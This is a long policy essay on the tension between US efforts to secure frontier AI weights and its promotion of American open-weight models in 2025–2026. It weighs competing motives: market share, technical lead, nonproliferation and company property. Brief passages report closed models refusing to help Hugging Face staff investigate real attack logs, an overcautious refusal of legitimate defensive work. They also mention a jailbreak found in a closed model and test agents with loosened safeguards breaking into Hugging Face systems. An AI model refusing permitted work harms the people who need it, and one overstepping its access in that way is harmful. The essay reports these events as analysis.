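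Competition with China probably mattered as well. Moonshot's new Kimi K3 had shaken investors' confidence in the American lead in July, and some officials in Washington had considered restricting open-weight models. Much of the tech industry objected, including Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, who argued that open models help AI development and security. Waiting for government tests would put American companies at a disadvantage against Chinese rivals that could publish at any time. The administration could not easily make the Chinese companies wait, so exempting American companies put both on an equal footing.

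Critics object that how a developer releases a model has little to do with what the model can do. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called for mandatory government reviews of both open and closed models. Anthropic competes with open-weight developers and would benefit if they faced the same reviews, though that does not make the argument wrong. *オープンウエイトは審査対象外 米AI安全審査に残る奇妙な線引き* (2026), a column on the Japanese technology site Cloud Watch, calls the exemption a "strange" place to draw the line. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation criticized the White House for showing the framework to a few companies but not to the public, saying this cast doubt on how the government evaluates advanced models.

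The events of June support the objection. Once Amazon found the jailbreak, Anthropic could add a filter, and the government could make the company withdraw the model in the meantime. Neither remedy works on published weights, so testing before release matters more for an open model than for a closed one of equal ability. Luta Security, a cybersecurity firm that opposed the suspension, predicted that many foreign and open-weight models would match Fable and Mythos within months. The firm was arguing against controls on closed models, but its prediction also weakens the case for exempting open ones, which depends on their remaining less capable than closed models.

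### Later changes

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence does not appear to have changed the exemption. Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed it on September 29. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Associated Press, September 2026) describes a voluntary agreement on internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. None of these terms determines which models the government tests. The accord covers Meta and Nvidia, so an outside auditor might review how they decide to publish a model, but nobody could enforce the auditor's findings in court.

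Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had proposed a larger change over the summer. He wanted an independent regulator, modeled on the American securities industry's self-regulatory body, that would give companies a significant say in safety reviews. When the framework came out, it was unclear whether it included his plan.

The exemption seems to have remained in place at the start of December 2026. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes a November Commerce Department rule, but the rule concerns Chinese developers who rent computing power on restricted chips through data centers abroad. Representative Lori Trahan was rewriting the FRONTIER Act to expand safety incident reporting and to require disclosures and audits when AI systems help build new models with little human involvement, but her Republican co-author had not agreed to the changes. Democrats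 had won both chambers in the November elections, and a group of business leaders was urging lawmakers to let the government halt the deployment of catastrophically risky models.

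## The case that the two policies fit together

Supporters of open models often deny that the two policies conflict. The Washington Examiner's *America can't afford to restrict open-source AI models* (2026), an opinion piece from August, argues that the choice between open and closed models is a false one and that the United States should lead in both. White House officials have also said they want both kinds to succeed, according to CNN's *Open vs. closed* (2026).

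People who think the two policies fit together can give three separate reasons. First, the guarded models and the published ones are different models with different uses. Second, a company that owns its weights can object to their theft even if it would be free to give them away. Third, they can argue that publishing weights makes people safer, which would make openness a security policy too.

### Different models for different jobs

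In August 2025, the month after the Action Plan came out, David Sacks, then the White House adviser on AI, wrote on X that five major American companies were competing on frontier models and that open source would probably have a major role as well. Axios' *David Sacks' "Goldilocks" scenario* reproduces the post. Sacks wrote that open models excelled at "providing 80-90% of the capability at 10-20% of the cost", which would appeal to customers who cared more about customization, control and cost than about having the best model. He wanted more American companies in that market because China had committed itself fully to open source.

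If Sacks is right, weight security and open release apply to different products. A lab guards its best model because customers pay a premium for the last 10 or 20 percent of capability, and because that margin keeps the United States ahead. Publishing a weaker model gives up neither advantage and may win users from Chinese open models. Revenue figures are consistent with this argument. In *Is Open-Source AI Really the Dangerous Path?*, Krikorian (2026), Mozilla's chief technology officer, cites a Mozilla report that found open models do about a third of the world's AI work but earn only about four percent of the revenue.

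Commercial incentives would also keep most frontier models closed even without a rule. Foundation Capital, a venture capital firm whose startups benefit from cheap models, points out in *The U.S. should build open models, not ban them* that an American lab earns most of its revenue from its model, and that publishing the weights lets anyone else sell access to it. American open models have therefore come mostly from universities, companies releasing models peripheral to their main product, and challengers trying to undercut a market leader.

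Kratsios, the science adviser who helped write the Action Plan, makes a broader version of the argument in an interview at Startup School 2026, an event run by the startup investor Y Combinator (Y Combinator, 2026, posted August 18). According to *What Is the White House's AI Action Plan?*, a written account of the interview by the software company MindStudio, he said that American leadership depends on having both closed and open models, which need to "work together". He also said the administration's position had not changed since the plan, despite rumors of an executive order against open weights. Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026) adds that rules penalizing open models would leave global leadership in them to other countries.

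Sacks gave no test behind his percentages, and nobody has a scale on which one model has exactly 85 percent of another's capability. Even if we accept his figures, they do not show that open models will stay harmless. Suppose open models always have a fixed share r of the frontier's capability, and a model becomes too dangerous to publish at some level D. Open models reach that level when

frontier capability = D / r

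If r is between 0.8 and 0.9, this happens once the frontier is 11 to 25 percent past D. Sacks's ratio measures how far open models trail the best closed ones, but a model's danger depends on its own capabilities. A gap that made open models safe to publish in 2025 might not make them safe a few years later, even if it never narrowed.

By July 2026 Sacks himself was worried about how small the gap with Chinese models had become. Axios' *Kimi K3's performance bolsters Sacks' case against AI regulation* quotes him saying that Moonshot's Kimi K3 was "scoring at or near the frontier" on several benchmarks. K3 was also the first Chinese model to top a ranking of how well models write the visible parts of websites. Developers can tune models to do well on benchmarks, so the scores may overstate K3's ability. But the UK's AI Security Institute put the best Chinese open models only four to seven months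 behind on hacking tasks, so they may not be far from the level that made Anthropic hold back Mythos in April. Sacks concluded that the United States should not slow itself down with approval procedures. His argument addresses the fear of losing to China, but not the fear that someone will misuse a strong open model.

K3 is Chinese, but Sacks's description still fits American open models fairly well. Foundation Capital says the United States has plenty of open models but few at the frontier. The government wants to change this. In August 2026 Cairncross, the national cyber director, told a security conference that the administration wanted American open source to be competitive and to become "the preferential adoption by planet Earth" (Nextgov, *Top cyber official wants US open-source AI adopted worldwide*, 2026). Bessent told Congress in September that more American open-source AI was key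 to countering China (Revell, *Bessent says US needs more open-source AI models to compete with China*, 2026).

If these officials succeed, American open models will be much closer to the frontier, and the argument that they are safely behind it will weaken. The officials could aim only to beat the Chinese open models without matching the closed American ones. But if the Chinese models are just months behind the closed American ones, an American open model that beat them would also be close to the frontier.

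Someone would also have to notice when an open model became too capable to publish. Kratsios opposes fixed thresholds based on computing power because they go out of date and governments find them hard to revise. He wants the government to be able to test models as they improve, although he called worries about biological risk "a bit overblown". His objection is sound against a number like the Diffusion Rule's 10^26 operations. It is weaker against a threshold based on what a model can do, like the one in the June 2026 order, which officials can move as models change. But that threshold does not help if, as reported, the August framework exempts open models.

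### The owner's choice

The Action Plan leaves the decision to publish weights to the developer, which suggests a defense of the two policies that does not depend on how capable the models are. Theft takes that decision away from the developer, and a government can protect against theft whatever the developer would choose. Trade secret law works in a similar way. A company can sue someone who steals its secret formula, but it can also publish the formula and give up the protection.

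The ownership view would explain why the plan offers companies help against hackers but does not tell them to keep their models closed. In the summer of 2026, Kratsios defended open models. He also called Moonshot's alleged copying of American technology "unacceptable", as The Decoder's *Silicon Valley's rift over open source pushes back contemplated White House bans* reports. On this view, the two positions are consistent because Anthropic had not agreed to let Moonshot train on its model.

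Security also lets developers choose when to release a model's weights. A lab might want to sell access to a model for a year and then publish it, or to spend several months testing it before release. Either plan works only if nobody steals the weights in the meantime. So even a company committed to open models has reason to want help against hackers.

The ownership argument's weakness is that it leaves out everyone except the owner and the thief. An article on Tech Policy Press argues that companies should have to reduce a model's risks to acceptable levels whether or not they make a "separate business decision" to release the weights. A chemical company's right to call the police if someone steals its explosives does not entitle it to hand them out to strangers. A developer deciding whether to publish also has no particular reason to give much weight to harms to other people. Discussing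 a bill in Congress, *AI #179 Part 2* by thezvi argues that no law can both let anyone publish any open model and deal with catastrophic risks.

Krikorian has a partial answer. A lab can cut off access only for its own customers, and the people most likely to do serious harm were never customers. Most labs publishing near-frontier weights are outside Washington's reach, and Hugging Face, the main site for sharing AI models, already hosts two million open models. Restricting an American developer would therefore protect few people. This argument is persuasive for a model no more dangerous than those already available, but not for the first open model to reach a dangerous level, which could well be American if the government's plans work.

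The government has not consistently followed the principle either. It overrode Anthropic's choice when it restricted Fable 5, and it pressed OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6. Hindustan Times' *How to Beat China and Make AI Safe*, an opinion piece that approves of the Fable decision, still describes the result as a licensing system without a law, a published standard or a way to appeal. Officials clearly think that danger can sometimes override a developer's choice, so they need another reason to leave open releases entirely to developers. The ownership argument shows that a government can oppose theft and allow publication without contradicting itself, but it gives no reason to think that publication is safe.

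### Openness as a form of security

Twenty-five companies and organizations signed *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (Nvidia, 2026), an open letter dated July 24, 2026. Nvidia's Jensen Huang, who had never posted on X before, publicized it there. Microsoft led the effort, according to *Open letters about AI development* (Willison, 2026). In the weeks before, senior officials had been debating sanctions on Chinese makers of open models and a ban on American cloud companies doing business with them, according to New York Times reporting summarized by The Decoder. The signatories do not mention China. They compare open weights with open-source software, which now supports most of the internet, and repeat the Action Plan's point about not depending on one supplier.

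On security, they accept that open weights carry "real and distinct risks" because developers cannot control the weights after releasing them, but they think a ban would be the wrong response. Attackers now use advanced AI, so defenders need comparably capable models to detect, simulate and respond to attacks. Relying on a few closed models also creates single points of failure, because hackers can breach closed models, users can misuse them, and they can fail in ways that outsiders cannot detect. Anyone can study an open model, find its weaknesses and develop safeguards for it.

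Events that summer supported parts of this argument. In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face's systems. Nextgov reports that OpenAI had loosened the cybersecurity safeguards of the agents' closed model for the test. Hugging Face's staff were using closed American models with their safeguards on, and these refused to help with parts of the investigation because the logs contained real attack commands. The staff turned to GLM-5.2, a Chinese open model, which they ran on their own servers.

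The June suspension of Mythos 5 is an even clearer example of a single point of failure, because one government letter cut off every partner's access.

Anthropic could avoid the problem Hugging Face had by giving more defenders access to models with fewer safeguards, as it did for the Mythos partners. That would not help anyone the company or the government excluded, or prevent another suspension.

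#### Who signed the letter

The signatories at launch included Meta, Microsoft, IBM, Palantir, Mozilla, Hugging Face and Mistral. OpenAI and Google joined the next day. Microsoft's copy of the letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), lists more than 270 signatories as of August 3, including Amazon, AMD, Intel and SpaceX. Foundation Capital calls Anthropic the only major AI company that did not sign.

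Many of the signatories would make more money if open models spread.

| Business | Some of the signatories | How open models help them |
|---|---|---|
| Chips and servers | Nvidia, AMD, Intel, Dell | Customers who run their own models need hardware |
| Cloud hosting | Microsoft, Amazon, Google, CoreWeave, Together AI | They can charge for running models that other companies trained |
| Software built on AI models | Box, ServiceNow, Perplexity, Replit | Cheaper models lower their costs |
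| Open models | Meta, Mistral, Reflection | Restrictions would apply to their own products |

When anyone can host a model, competition pushes its price down toward the cost of computing. Customers then spend less on the model, and a larger share of their spending goes to suppliers of computing power. GZERO Media's *Open vs. closed* (2026) names Microsoft and Nvidia as companies that gain in this way. Palantir had announced a project with Nvidia to build custom open models for US government agencies, according to AI Central's *Cui Bono*. Two days before the letter, a group representing 179 startups wrote to Kratsios and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick to defend access to foreign open models, which many of the startups depended on as a cheaper alternative.

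Closed developers had interests too. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) reported on July 22 that both companies wanted more scrutiny of open models, which would help them against cheaper competitors. Sacks warned that such rules could amount to regulatory capture, with big companies using safety rules to keep out smaller rivals. Foundation Capital doubts that OpenAI's signature on the letter meant much, since OpenAI had reportedly lobbied against Chinese open models in private. OpenAI told the New York Times that both open and closed models had a role. Chip and cloud companies would want open models to spread even if the models made nobody safer, so the letter's security claims need other evidence.

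#### Whether defenders would keep up

The argument that defenders need models as good as the attackers' assumes that defenders can use them as fast. A defender has to find a flaw, write a fix and get it installed on every affected system, while an attacker needs only one system that nobody has fixed yet. Large companies with good security teams may well come out ahead, but others probably won't. *New Policy Memo*, a newsletter from the Manhattan Institute, a free-market think tank, summarizes an article warning that the firms most at risk of attack also underinvest in defense. The same article describes how several government websites went offline after American, British and European agencies warned of major flaws in PHP, the programming language behind about 70 percent of websites. Some defenders will do better once open models lower the cost of finding and fixing flaws. Nvidia also launched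 an alliance, which grew to more than 230 members, to build open security tools. These might help organizations that can't build their own.

The comparison with open-source software has limits. When maintainers fix a flaw in a program, users who install the corrected version are safe from it. A developer can publish a new model with better safeguards, but an attacker can keep using the old one. Reading a model's weights is also much harder than reading a program's code. The Manhattan Institute, whose proposal on open models is described below, concedes that checking a model for hidden malicious instructions is challenging or even impossible.

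Biological weapons are a harder case. The letter's argument about defenders concerns cybersecurity, where defenders can often fix a flaw within days. Against a new disease, they would need vaccines, treatments and public health measures, which take far longer even with help from AI. Giving defenders the same model as attackers would do little to shorten that delay.

The signatories also want protections "tied to real and demonstrated harms", which is hard to reconcile with the risk they concede. If nobody can recall a model's weights, a rule that applies only after the model causes harm comes too late for that model, though it could still affect later releases. The Hindustan Times piece similarly criticizes the signatories for never explaining which weights are safe to release.

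This argument also conflicts with Sacks's. He defends open models partly because they are less capable than the best closed ones, but the signatories want defenders to have models comparable to those attackers use. Both can be true if most attackers use open models. Defenders would then need only the best open model, and frontier labs could keep their strongest models closed. But a state that stole a frontier model, or criminals who jailbroke one, would have a better model than defenders who rely on open ones. The signatories' case is therefore strongest against ordinary criminals, who are also the attackers that publishing models helps most.

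### A safe harbor for labs that publish

*An American Answer to China's Open AI Models*, an October 2026 Manhattan Institute policy memo by Arpit Gupta, Brandon Fuller and Sean Speer, tries to combine the two policies in one bargain. The big labs want to work together against security threats, including the theft and distillation of their models by Chinese companies, and have asked Congress for an antitrust safe harbor that would protect them from liability when they cooperate. Gupta and his colleagues would grant it on the condition that labs using it release capable open-weight versions of their models on a predictable schedule, once the models pass independent risk evaluations.

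American antitrust law restricts agreements between competitors. *AI Pacing Agreements*, an analysis by the law firm Holland & Knight, explains that courts could treat an agreement to slow down AI development as an unlawful limit on output, and that existing safe harbors give only partial protection. Sharing information about hackers probably carries less legal risk than agreeing to slow down, so the labs might not need the safe harbor enough to give up valuable models for it. The memo's conditions would apply only to labs that claimed the protection, so a lab that preferred to keep everything closed could decline it.

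Gupta and his colleagues think a schedule matters because American open releases have been voluntary and irregular. Developers cannot plan around them, so they build on Chinese models. The leading labs withhold even their older models, partly because they fear distillation. With regular releases, several companies would host each American model and compete on price, which is how Chinese models became cheap.

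The proposal improves on the arguments above by relying on independent evaluations to decide when a model is safe enough to publish, instead of assuming that open models are far enough behind. It also lets labs choose whether to take the deal. An earlier proposal, *Position* (2025), would go further and require frontier labs to release small "analog" versions of their models. Smaller models would probably be safer to publish, but they would be less likely to win users from the best Chinese ones.

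Gupta and his colleagues acknowledge that a suitable model must be strong enough to beat Chinese alternatives, safe enough to publish, and no threat to the labs' intellectual property. They argue that such models exist, but the range is narrow. The range will probably shrink as Chinese open models improve, because an American model will have to be stronger to compete, while the level at which a model becomes dangerous will stay about the same.

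The result would then depend on how the evaluators define risk. If they ask whether a model could help someone cause a catastrophe, they might have to block every American model good enough to compete. If they ask only about marginal risk, they could approve a dangerous model because an equally dangerous Chinese one is already available, reasoning that NTIA warned against in 2024. A fixed schedule would add to the pressure, since a failed evaluation would leave developers without the release they had planned for.

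## The case that the aim is market share, not nonproliferation

A government can protect closed models and promote open ones without contradicting itself, but that does not tell us why this government does both. One explanation is that the United States is competing with China for customers and influence, and that keeping dangerous capabilities out of people's hands comes second at best. The argument runs like this:

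1. If the government guarded weights because of what the models can do, it would count the publication of an equally capable model as at least as great a loss as a theft, since publication reaches far more people.
2. The government welcomes publication and has set no level of capability at which it would object.
3. So it guards weights for some other reason.
4. Officials say they will have won the race with China when most of the world uses American technology, so the reason is market share.

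The apparent contradiction between securing frontier weights and promoting open-weight models cannot establish that the aim is market share. A government could guard weights partly because they are dangerous and still welcome publication because it thinks the benefits are larger. If danger is not the reason, it might be guarding a technical lead or protecting companies' property. Officials' statements about the AI race are better evidence of the aim.

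### How officials define winning

On July 15, 2025, eight days before the Action Plan came out, David Sacks told an audience in Pittsburgh that the United States would have won the AI race if American companies had, say, 80 percent of the AI market in five years. If the Chinese technology company Huawei had 80 percent, it would mean "we did something very, very wrong", according to the Washington Examiner's *White House AI czar says US must outcompete China in technology innovation* (2025). MeriTalk's *Sacks Lays Out How US Can Win AI Race, Warns of Repercussions* quotes a version in which the 80 percent refers to global computing power. In that account, Sacks also said the government had to balance market share against security, by which he meant keeping advanced chips away from adversaries.

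Sriram Krishnan, a former venture capitalist, was then the senior White House policy adviser on AI. Broadband Breakfast's *Trump AI Advisor Touts Plan to Secure U.S. Leadership* (2025) reports that he told a Politico conference on September 16, 2025, that the world should be using American chips and models, not Chinese ones. The next day he gave Axios an interview, which it reported in *White House AI adviser targets market share in race with China* (2025). A follow-up Axios article, *How the White House defines the AI race with China*, quotes him as saying that "the metric is market share". He meant the whole AI stack of chips, models and applications, and he wanted most of the world to use the American one.

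Krishnan suggested measuring this by counting tokens. In principle, someone would add up all the tokens that AI systems process around the world and work out what part of them runs on American technology:

market share = tokens processed on American technology / tokens processed worldwide

Axios calls this aspirational, because nobody has a good way to measure how much people use Chinese technology. Open models make the problem worse, since outsiders cannot count the tokens a company processes on its own servers. In November 2026, a congressional report on Chinese open models warned that spending records from a service that passes requests to different models could "drastically understate" how much Americans use the Chinese ones (Uren, 2026, *China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War*). The measure is also ambiguous, because a Chinese open model running on Nvidia chips in an American data center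 raises the American share of chips but lowers the American share of models.

Krishnan's account of starting the job also suggests that competition shaped the administration's thinking about Chinese models from the beginning. In Law Disrupted's *Inside White House AI Policy*, a July 2026 podcast interview, he recalled that a few hours before he took office, the White House called him in. Officials up to the president wanted to know why a new model from the Chinese company DeepSeek was doing so well, and whether the Chinese could build such models very cheaply.

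All this is good evidence that the administration wanted people everywhere to use American technology and judged its success that way. It is weaker evidence of why the administration wanted to protect weights. Krishnan was talking about what the world buys and uses, and he told Axios that the goal served both economic dominance and national security. A measure of success can also differ from the purpose behind it. In the plan's introduction, which the defense think tank CNAS annotated in *Noteworthy* (2025), the White House wrote that whoever has the largest AI ecosystem will set global standards and gain economic and military benefits. If that is right, a government might pursue market share for the same reasons it pursues a technical lead.

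### Customers abroad

*Trump's AI Action Plan seeks customers, not partners* (2025), a comment from the British foreign policy institute Chatham House, argues that the plan treats the rest of the world as a market for the United States to supply before China does. The plan's complete packages of hardware, models and software would make partner countries depend on American companies, much as offices came to depend on Microsoft Office. Few countries could build an alternative. The United States has about three-quarters of the world's AI supercomputing performance, while the EU's planned AI computing centers and France's own projects look likely to add about 2 percent of global computing power once they open in 2027.

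Chatham House was surprised that the White House plan supported open models but not by the motive, which was presumably to get other countries to choose American models over Chinese ones. Supporters of the plan read it similarly. AEI, a conservative Washington think tank, welcomed the plan's treatment of open models as a strategic priority, especially for poorer countries, where it expects people to get access to AI mainly through open systems.

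Open models are an odd way to make customers dependent, though. A government that has downloaded an American model can keep running and altering it after a quarrel with Washington, which it could not do with a closed one. Chatham House concedes something similar when it says that countries such as Britain could build their own industries on American open models. Published weights also bring their developer little revenue. The United States would instead gain influence over the people who use them. *Tokenpolitik*, an article from the Washington think tank CSIS, cites RAND research on how open models work as soft power by shaping what developers learn, which standards they adopt and what they build. So the market-share rationale can explain support for open models if "share" includes use and influence as well as sales.

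### What each aim predicts

A better test of motive is to ask what the government would do if it had only one aim, then compare that with what it did. Possible aims include nonproliferation, a lead over China, market share, and protection of company property. If the aim were to protect property, the government would help AI companies against thieves as it would help any company with a trade secret.

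| Policy question | Nonproliferation | Lead over China | Market share | Company property |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| American open releases | Stop or delay any model above a danger level | Allow weaker models, keep the best ones closed | Encourage strong ones | Let the developer decide |
| Theft of weights | Prevent it for dangerous models, whoever the thief is | Prevent it for the best models, above all by China | Prevent it where the thief would compete for customers | Prevent it for every model |
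| Distillation | Stop it when it copies dangerous abilities | Stop Chinese developers from catching up | Stop cheap copies that win customers | Stop it when the owner has not agreed |
| Allies' access | Limit the most dangerous models even for allies | Allow it, with checks against leaks to China | Sell as much as possible | Let the company decide |
| What rules depend on | What the model can do | How far the model is ahead of Chinese ones | Whether the model is American | Whether the owner has agreed |

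The aims overlap, and a real government would mix them. But where all four lead to the same policy, we cannot infer from the policy which aim is behind it.

### Theft and distillation

All four aims give the government a reason to help companies guard against theft, so the Action Plan's offer of help does little to show which one it has. Market share explains the offer least well. A theft would reduce American market share only if a Chinese company sold the model, published it or used it to build a better one. If a foreign intelligence service stole a model and kept it secret, American companies would lose no customers, but a government worried about its technical lead would care much more. The White House gave "American leadership in AI" as its reason for this part of the plan, although that could mean leading the market as well as leading in capability.

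This is a problem for the four-step argument. Even if the government does not guard weights mainly because they are dangerous, the most natural alternative explanation is that it wants to stay ahead of China, which may have little to do with market share.

Opposition to distillation fits the aim of market share better than nonproliferation, because distillation often produces a cheaper competitor. CFR's *The Real AI Race Isn't About Models, It's About Compute* notes that by 2026 the Trump administration had denounced China for reverse engineering American models. The science adviser, Michael Kratsios, complained that a Chinese company had copied American technology without permission. That is an objection about property, whereas someone mainly worried about weapons would have asked what the copy could do.

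The November 2026 congressional report combined several of these aims. It recommended chip controls and a crackdown on distillation, and it called for the United States to build up its own open models, a proposal Uren singles out for praise. The report warned that Americans would come to depend on Chinese AI, which it described as a "deliberate PRC strategy". Uren finds it much vaguer about specific security risks, and thinks the larger danger is that American labs cannot compete with models that are good enough and far cheaper.

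### Allies and chips

The administration opened up access for allies, as one would expect if its aim were market share. In the Law Disrupted interview, Krishnan recalled ambassadors at a Paris summit in early 2025 who were angry that the Biden administration would not sell their countries technology that an American teenager could use. The Commerce Department dropped the Diffusion Rule and set up a program to export complete AI packages. According to CSIS, the government's export bank now offers loans and insurance for such deals, and Commerce has approved large chip purchases by G42 of the United Arab Emirates and Humain of Saudi Arabia. The buyers must meet reporting and security conditions, which make more sense if Washington also fears that the chips will end up in China than if it is interested only in sales.

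The lead rationale and the market-share rationale conflict most directly over chip sales to China itself. In 2025 the administration allowed Nvidia and AMD to sell some older chips there. Anthropic's Dario Amodei argued that selling chips to China is self-defeating even if the aim is market share, because the chips help Chinese companies build better models. Krishnan answered that the sales take revenue from Huawei and so slow its technical progress.

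In May, the commentator Zvi had gone further than Amodei, accusing the government in *Fighting Obvious Nonsense About AI Diffusion* (2025) of giving away its advantage in computing power for "some temporary market share". He thinks the race is about who builds the most advanced AI, so the chips matter more than the income from selling them.

But it was not willing to sacrifice all of it. Krishnan stressed in September 2025 that the government was not letting China buy America's best chips, or many of the older ones. Beijing had just given his argument some support by telling its technology companies to stop buying Nvidia's chips, perhaps because it too thought the purchases held Huawei back. Axios also points out that the administration was taking a cut of chipmakers' sales to China, which leaves American companies with less money to compete. None of the four aims explains that cut, though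 a government might simply want the revenue.

The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026 is the strongest evidence that market share is not the overriding aim. For 18 days the government kept people in allied countries from using two leading American models. This showed foreign companies that Washington could switch off an American product overnight, which is a good reason to look for a supplier elsewhere. The administration accepted the risk of losing customers because it was worried about what the models could do.

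### Open releases and the form of the rules

Nonproliferation is the weakest explanation for the policy on American open releases, because the government invited developers to publish and set no level of danger above which models should be withheld. Protecting company property explains why the plan left the choice to the developer, but not why officials wanted to promote open models. Market share explains the promotion. The aim of keeping a lead is also compatible with it, as long as the best closed models stay ahead.

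The market-share case would be stronger if the government had put more effort into open models. The Action Plan's recommended actions on them were modest, and later policy was uneven. Stan (2026) reports in *The US critical tech list has crypto, not open-weight AI* that, as of August 2026, the White House's list of 15 technologies critical to national security did not include open-weight AI. A list like this need not name every branch of a field, so the omission proves little, but it is hard to reconcile with a coordinated campaign that relied mainly on American open models.

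The government's June 2026 order set testing and access rules by models' cyber abilities, as one would expect if the aim were nonproliferation. The August framework reportedly also considered nationality and form of release. Between the two, the New York Times reported that the White House favored bans on particular Chinese open models over a ban on all of them. The Decoder's *US reportedly favors selective bans over blanket restrictions*, which summarizes the report, adds that even a recent Chinese model like Kimi K3 was well behind the leading Western models on cybersecurity tests. Such bans would have singled out models for being Chinese even though American ones were better at hacking.

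### The evidence that danger matters

Parts of the policy are hard to explain unless some officials wanted to keep dangerous capabilities from spreading. The Action Plan calls for tests of whether models could help with cyberattacks or weapons of mass destruction. Its biosecurity section calls for screening orders for synthetic DNA. It also directs the White House science office to help DNA suppliers share data, so that a customer rejected by one company as suspicious cannot simply try the next, and the government to press allies to adopt similar rules. A government that cared only about market share or its lead in AI would have little reason to do this, because terrorists are not competing with the United States in AI.

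Krishnan gave the clearest account of how the administration combined these concerns. He had left the White House by July 2026, when he spoke to Law Disrupted, and was not speaking for it. He said the government did not want bureaucracy but would step in when a model threatened national infrastructure, and that these positions were compatible. He recalled that the vice president used to ask who would protect the water treatment plant in Indiana that could not afford much security. The attacker might be a hostile state or a 17-year-old in Eastern Europe using other people's hacking tools. This is a nonproliferation rationale, although Krishnan had also said that the metric was market share.

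The testing Krishnan described would delay the spread of these abilities without preventing it. The government would see a powerful model "maybe a few days" before hostile people did, and would use the time to repair its systems. This helps against hacking, because the flaws can be fixed. Krishnan also wanted to test only a very small set of models with strong cyber abilities and perhaps one or two other dangerous abilities. He said the government did not care otherwise.

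He then made an argument for American open models that seems to conflict with this. He thought the American lead was small because developers can build open models "very, very close to the frontier", and that the United States had to find a way to win in open models too. If open models are that close, they may soon match the closed models that the government wanted to see early, without the government getting a few days' warning. Krishnan did not explain how to handle an open model that caught up.

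### From inconsistency to motive

These mismatches do not show that the government's talk of danger is a cover for commercial aims. A single hidden motive should produce a policy consistent with that motive, but this policy is inconsistent on all four rationales.

One reason is that no single person made the policy. Three officials signed the Action Plan: Kratsios as science adviser, Sacks as adviser on AI and crypto, and Marco Rubio as national security adviser. The Bureau of Industry and Security suspended Anthropic's models without having other agencies review the letter. CSIS lists programs at the Commerce and State departments and the federal finance agencies, and concludes that they "have yet to coalesce into a broader grand strategy". CSIS wants such a strategy and might have a high standard for what counts as one, but its account matches the disagreements about open models that officials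 described to the press.

The law also limits what the government can do. The June letter shut out foreigners and left Americans alone because the Commerce Department was using export controls, which apply only to foreigners. So although an American criminal could do as much damage with the models, the letter's focus on foreigners doesn't show that the department was unconcerned about misuse.

The decision to exempt Chinese models may also have been partly diplomatic, though no official has said so. The Straits Times' *China’s open-weight AI models to be spared US tests, sources say* notes that the exemption came less than two months before President Xi was due in Washington.

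Evidence supports one explanation over another only if it would be more likely under the first than under the second. In terms of odds:

odds after the evidence = odds before × (probability of the evidence under market share / probability of the evidence under nonproliferation)

The lack of compulsory security standards for AI labs is weak evidence that the government's aim is market share. As an illustration, a government pursuing market share might leave such standards out nine times in ten, and one worried about danger but opposed to regulation might leave them out eight times in ten. The ratio is 9/8, so the missing standards hardly change the odds. The exemption of open models from testing, however capable they are, is stronger evidence. A government pursuing market share might exempt them nine times in ten, but one worried about danger might do so only three times in ten, because the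 testing was voluntary anyway and covered very few models. The ratio is 3, so the exemption would triple the odds that the aim is market share. Someone who thinks the government's dislike of regulation would lead it to exempt open models whatever it feared would put the second chance higher than three in ten and get a smaller ratio.

Promoting American open models could also improve safety. Hedlin (2026), in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, argues that the United States should make safer open models a national priority or leave the field to China. If people around the world will use open models whatever Washington does, it matters how well those models resist attack. The Manhattan Institute memo cites independent tests in which Chinese open models were far easier to jailbreak and hijack than American ones. Better American models would protect ordinary users,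 who leave the safeguards in place, but would do little against someone who deliberately removes them. Officials have mostly given other reasons for supporting open models, such as American values and competition with China. Hedlin's argument therefore shows that a government concerned with safety could adopt this policy, but not that safety was this government's reason for doing so.

### What the pattern does rule out

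The record is consistent with a government that wants a lead, market share and protection for its companies, and that also worries about hackers and biological weapons. But it contradicts the claim that nonproliferation constrains the policy, so that the government gives up its other aims whenever they would spread a dangerous capability.

The US government has sometimes put nonproliferation ahead of market share for closed models. In June 2026 it gave up foreign customers for 18 days because of what two models could do. But it has no similar rule for open models, and limiting only closed models cannot contain a capability that open models also have. Under the August framework as reported, the government would ask to test a closed model but not an open one that was equally good at breaking into computer systems. A government that put nonproliferation first would be stricter with the open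 model, because nobody can withdraw it after release.

A defender of the framework might argue that the government has not stopped any American open model because none has yet become dangerous enough to consider stopping. That may be true, but it does not explain why the government gave up the chance to find out in advance whether a model is dangerous.

Two things would show that nonproliferation concerns had begun to limit the promotion of open models. One is a decision to apply the cyber threshold to open models before publication, which people familiar with the framework have suggested could happen if those models improve sharply. The other is officials asking an American developer to hold back its weights because of what the model could do. At the start of December 2026, there was no public sign of either.

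## How safety advocates answer

People who work on AI safety, meaning the prevention of catastrophes from advanced AI, generally support better weight security. They disagree about open models, mostly because they disagree about how long anyone can keep a dangerous capability from spreading. They have given at least five answers to the government's policy, and some conflict with one another as much as with the policy itself.

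### One threshold for theft and publication

Safety advocates argue that a model too dangerous for a thief to have is also too dangerous to publish. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) makes this argument part of a national security plan. Dan Hendrycks runs the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit. Eric Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang was then running the data company Scale AI.

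*Superintelligence Strategy* treats rival superpowers and terrorists as separate problems. For superpowers, it proposes a form of deterrence called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. A state that saw a rival heading for a decisive lead in AI would sabotage the project, so neither side could safely try for one. For terrorists, it proposes nonproliferation, which means tracking advanced chips, securing the weights of models that people could misuse, and building safeguards into the models. This second plan is purely about nonproliferation and has nothing to do with staying ahead of China.

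Hendrycks and his coauthors think that publishing the weights of a model that could help make weapons of mass destruction may be worse than a rival superpower stealing them. A superpower already has such weapons and strong reasons not to use them, while a terrorist group might get its first with the model's help. They would draw a red line at open-weight models with the skills of an expert virologist. They also think it implausible that any company could keep a superpower from stealing its weights. By this reasoning, a model past the red line should stay closed even if China has probably stolen it already.

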